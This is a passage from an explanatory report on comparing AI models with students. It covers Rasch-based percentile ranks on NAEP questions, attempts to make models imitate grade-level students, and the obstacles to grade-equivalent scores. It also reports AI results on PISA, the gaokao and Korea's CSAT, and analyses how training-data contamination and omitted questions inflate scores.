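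In the same analysis, two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, each got 44 of the 45 human sciences questions right, but their estimated abilities were 2.06 and 2.56. The estimates differ because a statistical model with slopes and guessing values also takes account of which question each one missed, whereas a Rasch model would have given them the same ability.

### Eleven models on NAEP questions

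*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) is the most direct attempt to compare language models with students in several American grades. The researchers collected 489 multiple-choice questions, 249 in math and 240 in reading, that NAEP had given to students in grades 4, 8 and 12. They left out any question with a diagram, table or picture. For each question, NAEP reports the percentage of students who chose each option.

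The method follows the worked example above. The researchers calculated each question's difficulty from the share of students who got it right. They then gave the questions to 11 models, estimated each model's ability with the Rasch model, and converted the ability to a percentile rank on the assumption that students had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They did this separately for each subject and grade. These are the percentile ranks of five of the models when the researchers simply asked them to answer the questions:

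| Model | Math, grade 4 | Math, grade 8 | Math, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Llama 2 model | 85.5 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 88.6 | 72.3 | 71.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 70.8 | 79.5 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 99.8 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 72.0 | 36.5 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 96.1 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 83.9 |
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 86.7 |

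The strong general-purpose models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and o3-mini, scored higher than the average student in both subjects and all three grades. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, and current systems are much stronger.

Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialized for math, ranked near the top in that subject but below the average student in eighth- and twelfth-grade reading. SocraticLM, a version further trained for tutoring, showed the same pattern. A single grade level for either model would be badly wrong in at least one subject.

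Llama 2, an older model, has the strangest results. In math, it ranked at the 86th percentile among fourth-graders, the 24th among eighth-graders and the 42nd among twelfth-graders. It got 43% of the eighth-grade questions and 42% of the twelfth-grade questions right, but it ranked higher among twelfth-graders because they did worse on their questions than eighth-graders did on theirs.

These ranks are less exact than their decimals suggest. The twelfth-grade math test had only about 60 questions, so by the Rasch model's margin of error, the Llama 2 model's rank of 42 could be anywhere from about 23 to 64 with a different set of similar questions. That range doesn't include error from the assumed standard deviation or from ignoring guessing. In the study, random guessing ranked between about the 1st and 7th percentiles, depending on the test.

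### Telling a model to answer like a fourth-grader

Srivatsa and colleagues also tested whether a model could match the average student if told to, using three versions of the instruction. In the shortest, they told the model it was an average student in a given grade. In the second, they added that its reasoning, knowledge and mistakes should fit that grade. In the longest, they told it to consider whether such a student would get the question right and, if not, to give the wrong answer the student would most likely choose.

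A model that perfectly followed the instruction to be an average student would score at the 50th percentile every time. On average the models moved closer to that target, but individual results were erratic. In fourth-grade reading, Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from the 99.7th to the 62nd on the same questions. In eighth-grade math, GPT-3.5 Turbo overshot the target, falling from the 71st percentile to the 12th. In twelfth-grade math, o3-mini rose from the 95th percentile to the 99th. No combination of model and instruction matched the average student across all subjects and grades, and the models trained for teaching did no better than the others.

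Newer models still don't reproduce students' scores when told to answer as a student. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave models a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian children in grades 4 to 6 had taken. They told each model to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always be right. The children averaged 69%, while GPT-5.4 scored 97% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%. The models' scores were also bunched near the top, while the children's were widely spread. On the researchers' measure of similarity between sets of scores, blind guessing was closer to the children than any of the models were.

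Models that are better at math can be worse at imitating students. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play whole classes of students at four skill levels and answer 631 NAEP math questions. They then checked whether the simulated classes tended to miss the same questions as real students. The best correlations were between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on the grade, and the Gemma models matched real students better than the Llama and Qwen models, which were stronger at math. But a high correlation shows only that the order of the questions by difficulty was roughly the same for simulated and real students. The simulated students could still score far higher on every question.

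Imitation can work when the instructions are much more specific. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) listed which fourth- or fifth-grade math skills an imaginary student had kept and which had been forgotten. When models were given both explicit rules and worked examples, their accuracy on each skill came close to the requested pattern. The typical error was 0.08 in fourth grade and 0.12 in fifth, on a scale where 1 is a complete mismatch with the requested accuracy on a skill. With only rules or only examples, it was between 0.46 and 0.59. Balog and Bakken had some success by instead limiting how many facts from a passage the model could use when answering.

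In both approaches, the researcher supplies the student's limits, and so has to know what a fourth-grader can't do before the model can leave it out. A convincing imitation of a fourth-grader is therefore no evidence that the model's own ability is at fourth-grade level. A model may also fail at the imitation because it is too good at the test.

### Why the NAEP ranks are not grade-equivalent scores

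The Llama 2 model's ranks of 86, 24 and 42 don't show what grade it is in. It beat most fourth-graders and lost to most eighth-graders, but the study can't support placing it in sixth grade, because the researchers set the average student's ability at zero separately in every grade. An ability of zero means an average fourth-grader in one calculation and an average twelfth-grader in another. The data don't give the distance between the two, because no student answered another grade's questions, a limitation Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge.

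The yearly math gains that Bloom and colleagues measured on other tests can roughly fill the gap, and they show that the model's rank doesn't change across grades as it would for a student with fixed math skills. On those tests, the average eighth-grader scored about 1.6 standard deviations above the average fourth-grader, so a student at the 86th percentile among fourth-graders would be at about the 30th among eighth-graders. The model was close to that, at the 24th. The average twelfth-grader scored another 0.6 standard deviations higher, so a student at the 24th percentile among eighth-graders would be at about the 9th among twelfth-graders. The model was at the 42nd, and a lucky set of questions is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Part of the difference may come from the assumptions about guessing and spread, and part may arise because different questions are hard for models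 and students.

Estimating a year's progress by dividing the gap between widely separated grades has misled people before. Thissen (2012), in *Validity Issues Involved in Cross-Grade Statements About NAEP Results*, describes how analysts turned a fall of about 3% in 17-year-olds' chance of answering a reading question correctly, between 1984 and 1986, into a drop of "a full grade level". They had divided the difference between the average scores of 13- and 17-year-olds by four. Students improve less each year as they get older, so a quarter of that difference was more than a year's progress for students near the end of high school.

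NAEP reports reading scores for all three grades on one scale, but according to Thissen, its analysts linked the grades only once, with data from 1992, and have maintained the scale within each grade since then. Twelfth-grade math has been on a separate scale since 2005. Thissen concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to support statements about a year's growth on NAEP, or to say that a group of eighth-graders performs like a group of twelfth-graders.

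### What a true grade-equivalent score would require

The main thing missing is a set of questions that students in neighboring grades have all answered. Thissen suggests giving the same NAEP test to grades 3, 4 and 5, and another to grades 7, 8 and 9, to find out how many points a year of growth is worth, though he warns that this would be expensive. To place an AI anywhere between third and twelfth grade, the chain of shared questions would have to run through every grade, since links four years apart are not enough. Thissen cites the testing specialist Wendy Yen, who compared a vertical scale to a folding ruler. Each section is straight, but the ruler can bend at the hinges because what the tests measure changes as children get older.

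Some of this data already exists. NAEP used to give some blocks of questions to more than one grade, in math until 2009. Publishers of vertical scales have to collect it anyway. The *2014 NAPLAN technical report*, from Australia's National Assessment Program, has an appendix of statistics on the questions that link the tests for different school years. The quickest way to get a grade-equivalent score for an AI would probably be to give it a test series that already has a vertical scale and look up its result in the publisher's norm table.

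Once the grades are linked, the last step is to interpolate between them, as publishers do for students. For example, if the average fourth- and fifth-graders were at 0.8 and 1.4 logits in spring, a system with an ability of 1.1 logits would have a grade-equivalent score of 5.3.

The researcher would also need individual students' answers to measure how widely abilities vary and how much guessing contributes. NCES has done part of this work for released NAEP questions and publishes its estimated difficulty values, slopes and guessing values. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) used these values to calculate how often an average student should get each question right. A study of AI ability could use the NCES values instead of the Rasch shortcut, although they still wouldn't connect one grade to another.

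The AI would have to take the test as students do, including any diagrams and any questions without answer options. The test would also need questions hard enough that the AI gets a fair number wrong, which is a serious obstacle for the strongest systems. Llama 3.1 70B was already at the 96th percentile among twelfth-graders in math, and a grade-equivalent scale has no grade above twelfth to place it in. The method works best for systems weaker than a typical high-school graduate, and few current systems are that weak.

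The evidence so far is against using language models to play the missing students, although it would be much cheaper than testing real ones in every grade. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, found that no single model reproduced the range of ability among college algebra students, although a mixture of six models came closer. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains how differences between simulated and real test-takers distort estimates of question difficulty. If the simulated test-takers' overall level is too high or too low, all the estimates shift, and if they are too much alike, the estimates bunch together. The questions may still be in the right order from easy to hard, but the distances between grades, which a grade-equivalent score depends on, would be wrong.

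## What AI systems have scored on school and entrance exams

Most published results for AI on school exams are raw scores rather than grade equivalents. A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing which system took the exam, which questions the researchers left out and who marked the answers. The best-known results differ on all three. In a contest that ended in February 2016, the winning program got 59% of eighth-grade science questions right. In November 2026, a single model answered every math and English reading question that a reporter gave it from South Korea's university entrance exam.

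### The case for school tests, and the scores in 2016

Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student*, sought a better test of machine intelligence than the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it take it for a human. They argued that school exams require four abilities they would expect of an intelligent machine: answering a wide variety of questions, answering complex ones, showing common sense and knowledge of the world, and acquiring new knowledge on a large scale. They reasoned that exams require the last ability because nobody had managed to write all the necessary knowledge into a program by hand.

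Clark and Etzioni also considered whether a program could pass by matching words alone. One fourth-grade question asks which surface would be best for a roller-skate race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. "Sand" often appears near "surface", and "grass" near "race", so a program that counts such pairings can easily choose the wrong answer. Answering correctly requires knowing that skates roll best on a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth. Other questions, such as the name for the movement of soil by wind or water, need only a lookup, so simple programs could start with those. Clark and Etzioni didn't think a machine that passed would necessarily be intelligent, and they wanted school tests to be part of a larger set that might also cover vision, robotics and conversation.

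At that point Aristo, the Allen Institute's program, averaged 75% on New York's fourth-grade science questions, 63% on eighth-grade questions and 41% on twelfth-grade questions. The questions were multiple-choice and had no diagrams, and guessing would give about 25%. Clark and Etzioni wrote that no system came close to passing a full fourth-grade science exam. A Japanese project to build an AI that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam ended the same year.

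The Allen Institute also invited others to try, in a four-month contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 700 teams entered. They had to finish their programs using a smaller set of questions before the organizers released the final set of 2,283 eighth-grade multiple-choice questions. The winner, Chaim Linhart of Israel, scored 59.31%, and the next two teams scored 58.34% and 58.26%.

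Linhart's program searched study guides, open textbooks and Wikipedia for text that matched a question and each of its possible answers. He estimated that a program could score 55% with these searches alone. The last few points came from clues in how a question was written, which require no knowledge of science, such as its length or whether one of the options referred to the others, as "none of the above" does.

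All three winners thought that a score of 80% or more would require reasoning about what the questions meant. All of their programs missed a question that asked what earthquakes tell scientists about the history of the planet. The right answer is that the continents are continually moving. A wrong option, that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago, is a true statement about the planet's history, so a program can find plenty of text that supports it.

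### Aristo's rise to over 90%

Clark and colleagues compared Aristo's 91.6% in 2019 with the contest winner's 59.3%, and described the change as a rise from roughly 60% to over 90% in three years. However, the contest used 2,283 questions from an unnamed mix of eighth-grade material, while Aristo's 91.6% is 109 right answers out of 119 questions from the New York Regents exams. A fairer starting point is the 63% that Aristo had scored on Regents questions by 2016, which makes the gain about 29 points instead of 32. With only 119 questions, the 2019 score also has a margin of error of about five points either way. Both the three-point difference and the margin of error are small compared with the gain.

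The twelfth-grade result attracted less attention but is better evidence of progress. Aristo's score rose from 41% to over 83%, and the later test had 632 questions, which reduces the margin of error to about three points.

Aristo combined eight programs that each tried to answer the question. Most of the improvement came from those built on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that were new at the time. The team trained these first on a large set of general reading-comprehension questions and then on science questions, including past Regents exams. They put each Regents exam entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so Aristo practiced on some exams and was tested on others, much like a student who studies past papers. For each test question, Aristo retrieved related sentences from a collection of texts and gave them to the language model along with each possible answer.

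Clues in the wording of the answers, of the kind Linhart's program exploited, explain only a small part of Aristo's result. The team trained a version that was given only the answer options, and it scored 38% across the science tests, which is better than guessing but far below the full system. They also added four more wrong answers to each question, chosen because they fooled Aristo, and its scores fell by about 10% on average.

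Aristo still depended heavily on finding the right text. In 17 of the 30 practice-question mistakes the team examined, none of the retrieved sentences supported the right answer. For example, Aristo missed a question about how eagles and pelicans differ in catching food because no sentence in its collection compared the two birds. It also missed a question about how long the Moon takes to go around the Earth, even though it had found several sentences giving 27.3 days. It didn't match that figure to the option "30 days" and chose 365.

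The excluded questions limit the claim more than these errors do. Aristo attempted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Another quarter are multiple choice with a diagram, 5% ask for a written answer without a diagram, and 45% ask for a written answer and include a diagram. If Aristo had taken the whole exam and left the rest blank, it would have answered about 23% of the questions correctly. On the twelfth-grade exam, where it could attempt 40% of the questions, the figure would have been about 33%. The 2019 result shows mastery of one kind of question, but nobody had yet shown that a machine could pass the full eighth-grade exam.

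### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA questions

The next widely cited results come from the OECD, which tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4 replaced it as OpenAI's best model in March 2023. The OECD published its results in more than one place, and the figures don't all agree. *Putting AI to the test*, an OECD paper from July 2023, gives mathematics scores of 35% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. *ChatGPT and PISA*, Schleicher's post on the OECD's education blog, gives 28% and 46%. The reading scores and the first pair of science scores below come from *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, an OECD web page that summarizes the trials.

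| Subject and source | Earlier model | GPT-4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, OECD web page | 73% | 85% | 12 |
| Science, OECD web page | 66% | 84% | 18 |
| Science, Schleicher | 65% | 85% | 20 |
| Mathematics, OECD paper | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| Mathematics, Schleicher | 28% | 46% | 18 |

The science figures are nearly the same, so the conflict is confined to mathematics. Neither Schleicher's post nor the paper's summary explains it. Schleicher dates the first test to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. If that date is right, the OECD must have tested an older model, which might explain why his first score is lower. It wouldn't explain why GPT-4's March 2023 score is 46% in his post and 40% in the paper. A change in how strictly the OECD marked the answers is also unlikely to be the whole reason. Stricter marking would normally lower both scores, but the paper's first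 score is higher than Schleicher's and its second is lower.

The most likely explanation is that the OECD changed the set of mathematics questions or ran the test again. It had time to do so, since it presented "unpublished results for ChatGPT" at a conference on March 28, 2023, more than three months before the paper appeared. The set of questions may also have been small. A related study in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) used 20 released PISA science questions, and Schleicher's science scores of 65% and 85% correspond to 13 and 17 right answers out of 20. If the mathematics set was of a similar size, one or two answers would be enough to move a score from 40% to 46%.

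The paper's figures are the better ones to cite, because they include a score for students, who answered 51% of the mathematics tasks correctly on average. GPT-4 was behind the students in mathematics by 11 points in the paper's figures and by five in Schleicher's. The OECD reports that both models were ahead of the average student in reading and science. The discrepancy is a bigger problem for measuring the speed of progress, because the gain in mathematics is more than three times as large in one account as in the other.

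The OECD's 20-point rule can't be used to convert GPT-4's shortfall into school years, because the trials gave only the percentage of tasks the models answered correctly, not a PISA score.

GPT-4 did much better in mathematics on another exam from the same month, the SAT, which is an entrance exam for American colleges. The OECD's *Generative AI in the classroom* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's own results, in which GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in math, at about the 89th percentile, and GPT-3.5 scored 590, at about the 70th. GPT-4 was thus ahead of most college applicants on the SAT but behind the average 15-year-old on PISA, and a journalist who had seen only the SAT result would have placed it several grades higher than one who had seen only the PISA result. The tests differ in their questions and in the students who take them, and different organizations gave them to the model.

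### PISA questions with newer models

By late 2025, text-only PISA questions had become easy for the best models. For *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) collected 25 released multiple-choice PISA questions, 11 in mathematics and 14 in reading, along with their official translations into 43 languages. They left out questions that needed an image or a written answer. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November 2025, each question five times in each language.

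Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 can both reason at length before answering, and users can set how much they reason. At the highest setting, Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.6% right and GPT-5.1 got 95.7%, averaged over all the languages. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 fell to 78.9%. Users can't turn reasoning off in Claude Opus 4.5, so the researchers substituted a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 87.5%.

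PISA also rates each question's difficulty on levels from 1 to 6. Sapenov and Savelka report the scores by difficulty only with all five of their settings pooled, including two without reasoning:

| PISA difficulty | Number of questions | Claude models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–2 | 10 | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Levels 3–4 | 6 | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Levels 5–6 | 9 | 80.0% | 75.6% |

At their highest settings, the best models miss less than a fifth of the hardest questions. Claude's overall error rate of 3.4% at that setting means an average of less than one wrong answer per run of 25 questions. Even if all of those errors were on the nine hardest questions, Claude would have got about 91% of them right. The same calculation for GPT-5.1 gives at least 88%. Most of the weakness in the bottom row comes from the settings with little or no reasoning.

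Scores varied somewhat with the language of the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered every question correctly on all five attempts in seven languages, including English, but scored 88% in Greek. Google's machine translations were no harder for the models than PISA's official ones.

Sapenov and Savelka conclude that the models perform about as well as 15-year-olds are expected to, but they give no student scores for these 25 questions. They probably understate the models' performance. Students averaged 51% on the mathematics tasks in the OECD's trials, while GPT-5.1 averaged 82% on the mathematics questions here, even with its weakest settings included. However, the questions were different, and the ones here required no images, which helps a language model.

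Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *PISA-BENCH*, tested AI models on 122 questions that can't be answered without looking at a picture, such as one about dice seen from above. The questions came from PISA tests of 2012 and earlier. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 71.0% right in English and averaged 67.8% over six languages. Questions about space and geometry were the hardest, with error rates between 50% and 79% across languages.

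Much of the drop from about 96% to 71% probably reflects the age and type of the model rather than the added difficulty of images. GPT-4o came out in 2024, a year and a half before GPT-5.1, and it doesn't reason at length before answering. GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off scored 76.8% on the text-only questions in English, not much better than GPT-4o's 71% on the questions with images. Current systems also read images far better than GPT-4o did, so its score is a poor guide to what they would get.

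The questions in PISA-BENCH differ slightly from the ones students answered. Haller and colleagues used GPT-4o to write answer options where the originals had none and to reword some questions to fit, and they used GPT-4 for the translations. Human annotators checked the English questions and some of the translations. A language model marked the answers by comparing them with the official solutions, which makes it possible to mark thousands of free-form answers cheaply. PISA marks students' answers through a different process, so the scores aren't directly comparable with students' results.

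### The gaokao, June 2026

Unlike these two collections, China's national university entrance exam, the gaokao, is an exam that students sit in one go, with papers that vary by province. The most complete recent result on an exam of this kind comes from the research institute of a Guangzhou newspaper, which gave the June 2026 gaokao to eight Chinese and American models (Yangcheng Evening News 羊城晚报, 2026, *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*).

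Each model took Chinese, mathematics and English, plus the subjects of two tracks, one with physics, chemistry and biology and the other with history, politics and geography. The testers used the web version of each model at its deepest reasoning setting, gave all of them the same instructions and accepted their first answers unedited. They marked questions with fixed answers against the official standard. Two experienced teachers independently marked the essays and worked solutions without knowing which model had written them.

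Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied for first in the physics track with 708 points out of 750, or 94%. That score would put them among the top candidates in Guangdong province, whose exact scores the authorities withhold. In the history track, only Spark X2 passed 700.

This is a stronger test than most because its blind marking covers the long written answers that earlier studies left out. Essay scores ranged from 53 to 57 out of 60. The testers compiled the exam questions by comparing several versions circulating online, so the questions may differ in places from those in the real papers. They couldn't get a complete copy of Guangdong's geography exam, so they used Shandong province's, which they judged to be similar. All the models answered the same questions, so the ranking is fair in that respect, but the comparison with Guangdong's students is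 less exact, particularly in the history track.

The models lost some marks for reasons that had little to do with knowledge. The markers took a point off the best essay because it was 1,228 characters long. Spark X2 lost two of the 17 points on the last mathematics question for using notation from university mathematics. A teacher has good reasons to mark a student down for this, but it is weak evidence that a model falls short of a school-leaver's level.

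### Korea's CSAT, November 2026

AI systems scored even higher on South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT). Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, gave three AI systems questions from that month's exam and checked their answers against the official key. The systems received all 28 English reading questions, but not the listening part, and 46 mathematics questions. These covered all three mathematics electives, although a student takes only one.

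| System | English reading, out of 28 | Mathematics, out of 46 | Errors and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid | 28 | 46 | None |
| Perplexity, free | 27 | 44 | One wrong; two unanswered |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 | 32 | Two wrong; 12 marked "unconfirmed" |

Claude answered all 74 questions in less than five minutes, by its own estimate. The formulas in the exam file had turned into garbled text, so by its own account it converted the pages into images and read those. It also used Python, a programming language, to check two probability questions by listing every possible combination. Students can't use Python in the exam room, though this difference affected only two answers.

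Perplexity, an AI search service, failed to answer two questions because it couldn't reliably read a chart and a graph from the file. Its one wrong answer was about the area of a triangle inside a prism.

ChatGPT's mathematics score depends on how one counts the 12 answers it marked as unconfirmed. It answered the other 34 questions firmly and got 32 of them (94%) right. Jung counted the 12 unconfirmed answers as failures, as an exam would count blanks, which lowers the score to 70%. But an unsure student would usually have written something down and picked up a few marks.

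Jung warns that this was not a controlled ranking. The three systems had different settings and tools, and the times were approximate. Each system also made only one attempt, so luck could have affected the results. The result is still good evidence that at least one publicly available system could get full marks on these parts of a demanding exam.

### Little room left at the top

The strongest systems now score close to the maximum on school tests. A perfect score on 74 questions is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 96% to 100%, at 95% confidence. If Anthropic released a much better model next year, it could at best score 74 again on a similar exam, so the exam could show that a later model was worse but not that it was better. The gaokao leaves a little more room, since the top score is 42 points short of full marks, though part of that gap depends on how teachers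 judge an essay or the way a solution is set out.

This ceiling applies to the best models at their best settings, and many people use something else. In November 2026, different AI products scored 46, 44 and 32 out of 46 on the same mathematics questions, so the claim that AI had reached the level of a top Korean student in mathematics was true of one system and false of another. The setting can matter more than the company. On the PISA questions, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were less than one point apart at the highest level of reasoning, but GPT-5.1 lost almost 17 points with reasoning off. A forecast that AI will reach some score therefore has to specify the system, its settings and its tools.

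## How prior exposure, question choice and the comparison group change a score

When a student gets 90% on a science exam, the school can usually assume that the student had not seen the questions, had to answer all of them and worked alone within a time limit. Nobody can assume this of an AI system. Its training data may have included the questions, or it may have skipped those with diagrams or had 32 attempts at each problem. Its percentile rank also depends on which people the researchers compare it with. Some of these differences change the result by a point or two and others by more than 25, and a few make AI look worse than it is.

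### Questions the system has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in an AI system's training data. The internet text that language models learn from includes many old exams and their answers. A model that has memorized an answer can give it without being able to solve the problem.

How much memorized answers raise a model's score depends on how well it can solve new questions. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 30% of a test and can solve 60% of new questions. It scores 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, or 72%, instead of 60%.

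| Share of new questions the model can solve | Score with 30% of answers memorized | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 18 |
| 60% | 72% | 12 |
| 80% | 86% | 6 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 |

A strong model gains little, because it would have solved most of the memorized questions anyway.

One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with a similar number of steps and answers of similar size. When they hid one new problem among four old ones, people picked it out 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The worst models scored about 8% lower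 on the new problems, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Scores also tended to drop more for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text, which suggests that some had partly memorized it.

Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the best models scored about as well on new problems as on the original test. Their developers might have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models might have been able to solve problems they hadn't seen. They leaned toward the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on the new problems, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Even a contaminated model could have real ability. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

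In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the rewritten ones, though for GPT-4o the difference was negligible. They suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesized that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

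The data didn't fully support that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. The rewritten questions also contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and allowing for this explained the drop in four of the eight. Only two models seemed to depend purely on learned patterns. All 20 were fairly small and none was newer than the original study, so these results can't settle the question for current systems.

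*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is one of two studies that tested stronger models. It gave several sets of rewritten problems to 14 models, including GPT-5.1. On average, accuracy was 2.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and 4.0 points lower on problems with a new story but the same calculation. The 4.0-point drop is probably too large, because the researchers tried to avoid easy questions by throwing out many of the versions on which three other models agreed. Some rewrites changed the numbers by mistake, and models still gave the answer to the original problem, which is a direct sign of memorization.

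*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) reworded 130 high-school-level math problems. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 96.1% to 96.4%, while a small Nvidia model's fell from 75.4% to 63.8%. The rewording kept the numbers and answers, so a model that recognized a problem could still have recalled its answer. A small drop is therefore good evidence that a model can cope with new wording, but weaker evidence that it hadn't seen the problem.

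### Catching a model in the act

A more direct test checks whether a model can write out test questions that are not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes such a test on four base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved problems and one unsolved problem, and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write other questions from the same test, with answers, and reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test questions in all. The other three models reproduced 0.8%, 4.4% and 5.1%.

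ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K under normal scoring. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, its score fell to 17.2%. This is a deliberately harsh lower limit and a poor estimate of ability, since ERNIE could earn points on only 19.9% of the test. It answered about 86% of those remaining questions correctly (17.2 of 19.9 points). If they are typical of the test and ERNIE hadn't seen them, contamination raised its score by about five points. The true effect may be larger, because a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it. For the same reason, the low figures for the other three models don't prove that they are uncontaminated.

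Researchers can also test models that don't recite by hiding one of a question's answer options and asking the model to guess it. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed options from established tests much more often than options from newly written ones. A correct guess doesn't prove that the model has seen the question, because some options follow a pattern. *BenchMarker* (2026) instead describes a tool that searches the web for each question. About 86% of the questions it flagged were online, but it missed many others that were.

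Developers can delete exact copies of test questions from their training data, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions may remain. This kind of exposure is hard to separate from study, since a student who works through past papers also sees questions similar to those on the exam, which is generally considered legitimate preparation. The clearest difference is whether the test-taker has seen the answer to the exact question being asked.

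### Exams too new to have been in the training data

The best way to rule out contamination is to use an exam written after the model was trained. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is a project built around new math contests. It compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a qualifying contest for the US math olympiad, using human results to adjust for any change in difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the older edition than the human results would predict, and one did about 40 points better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest that is less likely to be in training data.

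The top scores on the new contests were also high. GPT-5 got 95.0% on the 2025 AIME and 88.3% on the 2025 HMMT, compared with 84.4% and 66.8% for the top 1% of human contestants. However, both contests took place in February and GPT-5 came out in August, so its scores don't rule out contamination. Some questions also weren't entirely new, as Balunovic and colleagues found that problems similar to eight of the 30 AIME questions were already online.

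Evidence from 2026 is better. MathArena now draws its questions from recent research papers and replaces them regularly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that models almost always do about equally well on question sets from before and after the models' release. If memorization were important there, models would do better on the older sets. Among school exams, the Korean test provides the strongest evidence, because Jung published Claude's perfect score the day after students sat the exam, which left no realistic time to train a model on the questions. A system with internet access could still have looked up the official answers, and MathArena blocks internet access for this reason. However, Claude described working the problems out from images of the pages.

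Contamination therefore no longer convincingly explains the best systems' top marks on school exams. It remains a serious problem for comparing weaker models and for measuring progress on old tests, where scores may rise partly because the answers have spread.

### Questions left out of the test

Researchers often drop questions that are awkward to give to a model or to mark, such as those that involve diagrams, essays or practical work. Suppose they keep 60% of a test, and a system gets 95% on that part but would get 50% on the rest. Its score on the whole test would be 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77%, so dropping the questions raises its score by 18 percentage points.

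If the system isn't tested on the missing questions, its score on the whole test could be anywhere from 57%, if it would get them all wrong, to 97%, if it would get them all right. We can't assume that it would also score 95% on the missing questions, since researchers often leave questions out because the system can't handle them.

When an AI system is scored on only part of a test, the students' score has to be recalculated for the same part. Suppose the system gets 95% on the part that was kept, while the typical student gets 70% on that part and 45% on the rest, or 60% overall. Comparing the system's 95% with the student's 60% gives a lead of 35 points, but the lead is 25 points on the part that was kept and 17 points on the whole test, where the system gets 77%.

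Addepto's *Can an LLM get an IQ score?*, a blog post from an AI consultancy, gives a measured case. It reports how several models did on questions from Math Kangaroo, a contest for schoolchildren:

| Model | Text-only questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5 | 95.2% | 66.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 95.2% | 58.0% |

On a contest that was 60% text, GPT-5 would score about 84% overall. A text-only test would also have shown a three-way tie, hiding a difference of more than 11 points between Gemini and Grok. These are 2025 models and the gap has probably narrowed since, but checking this requires a test that includes the images.

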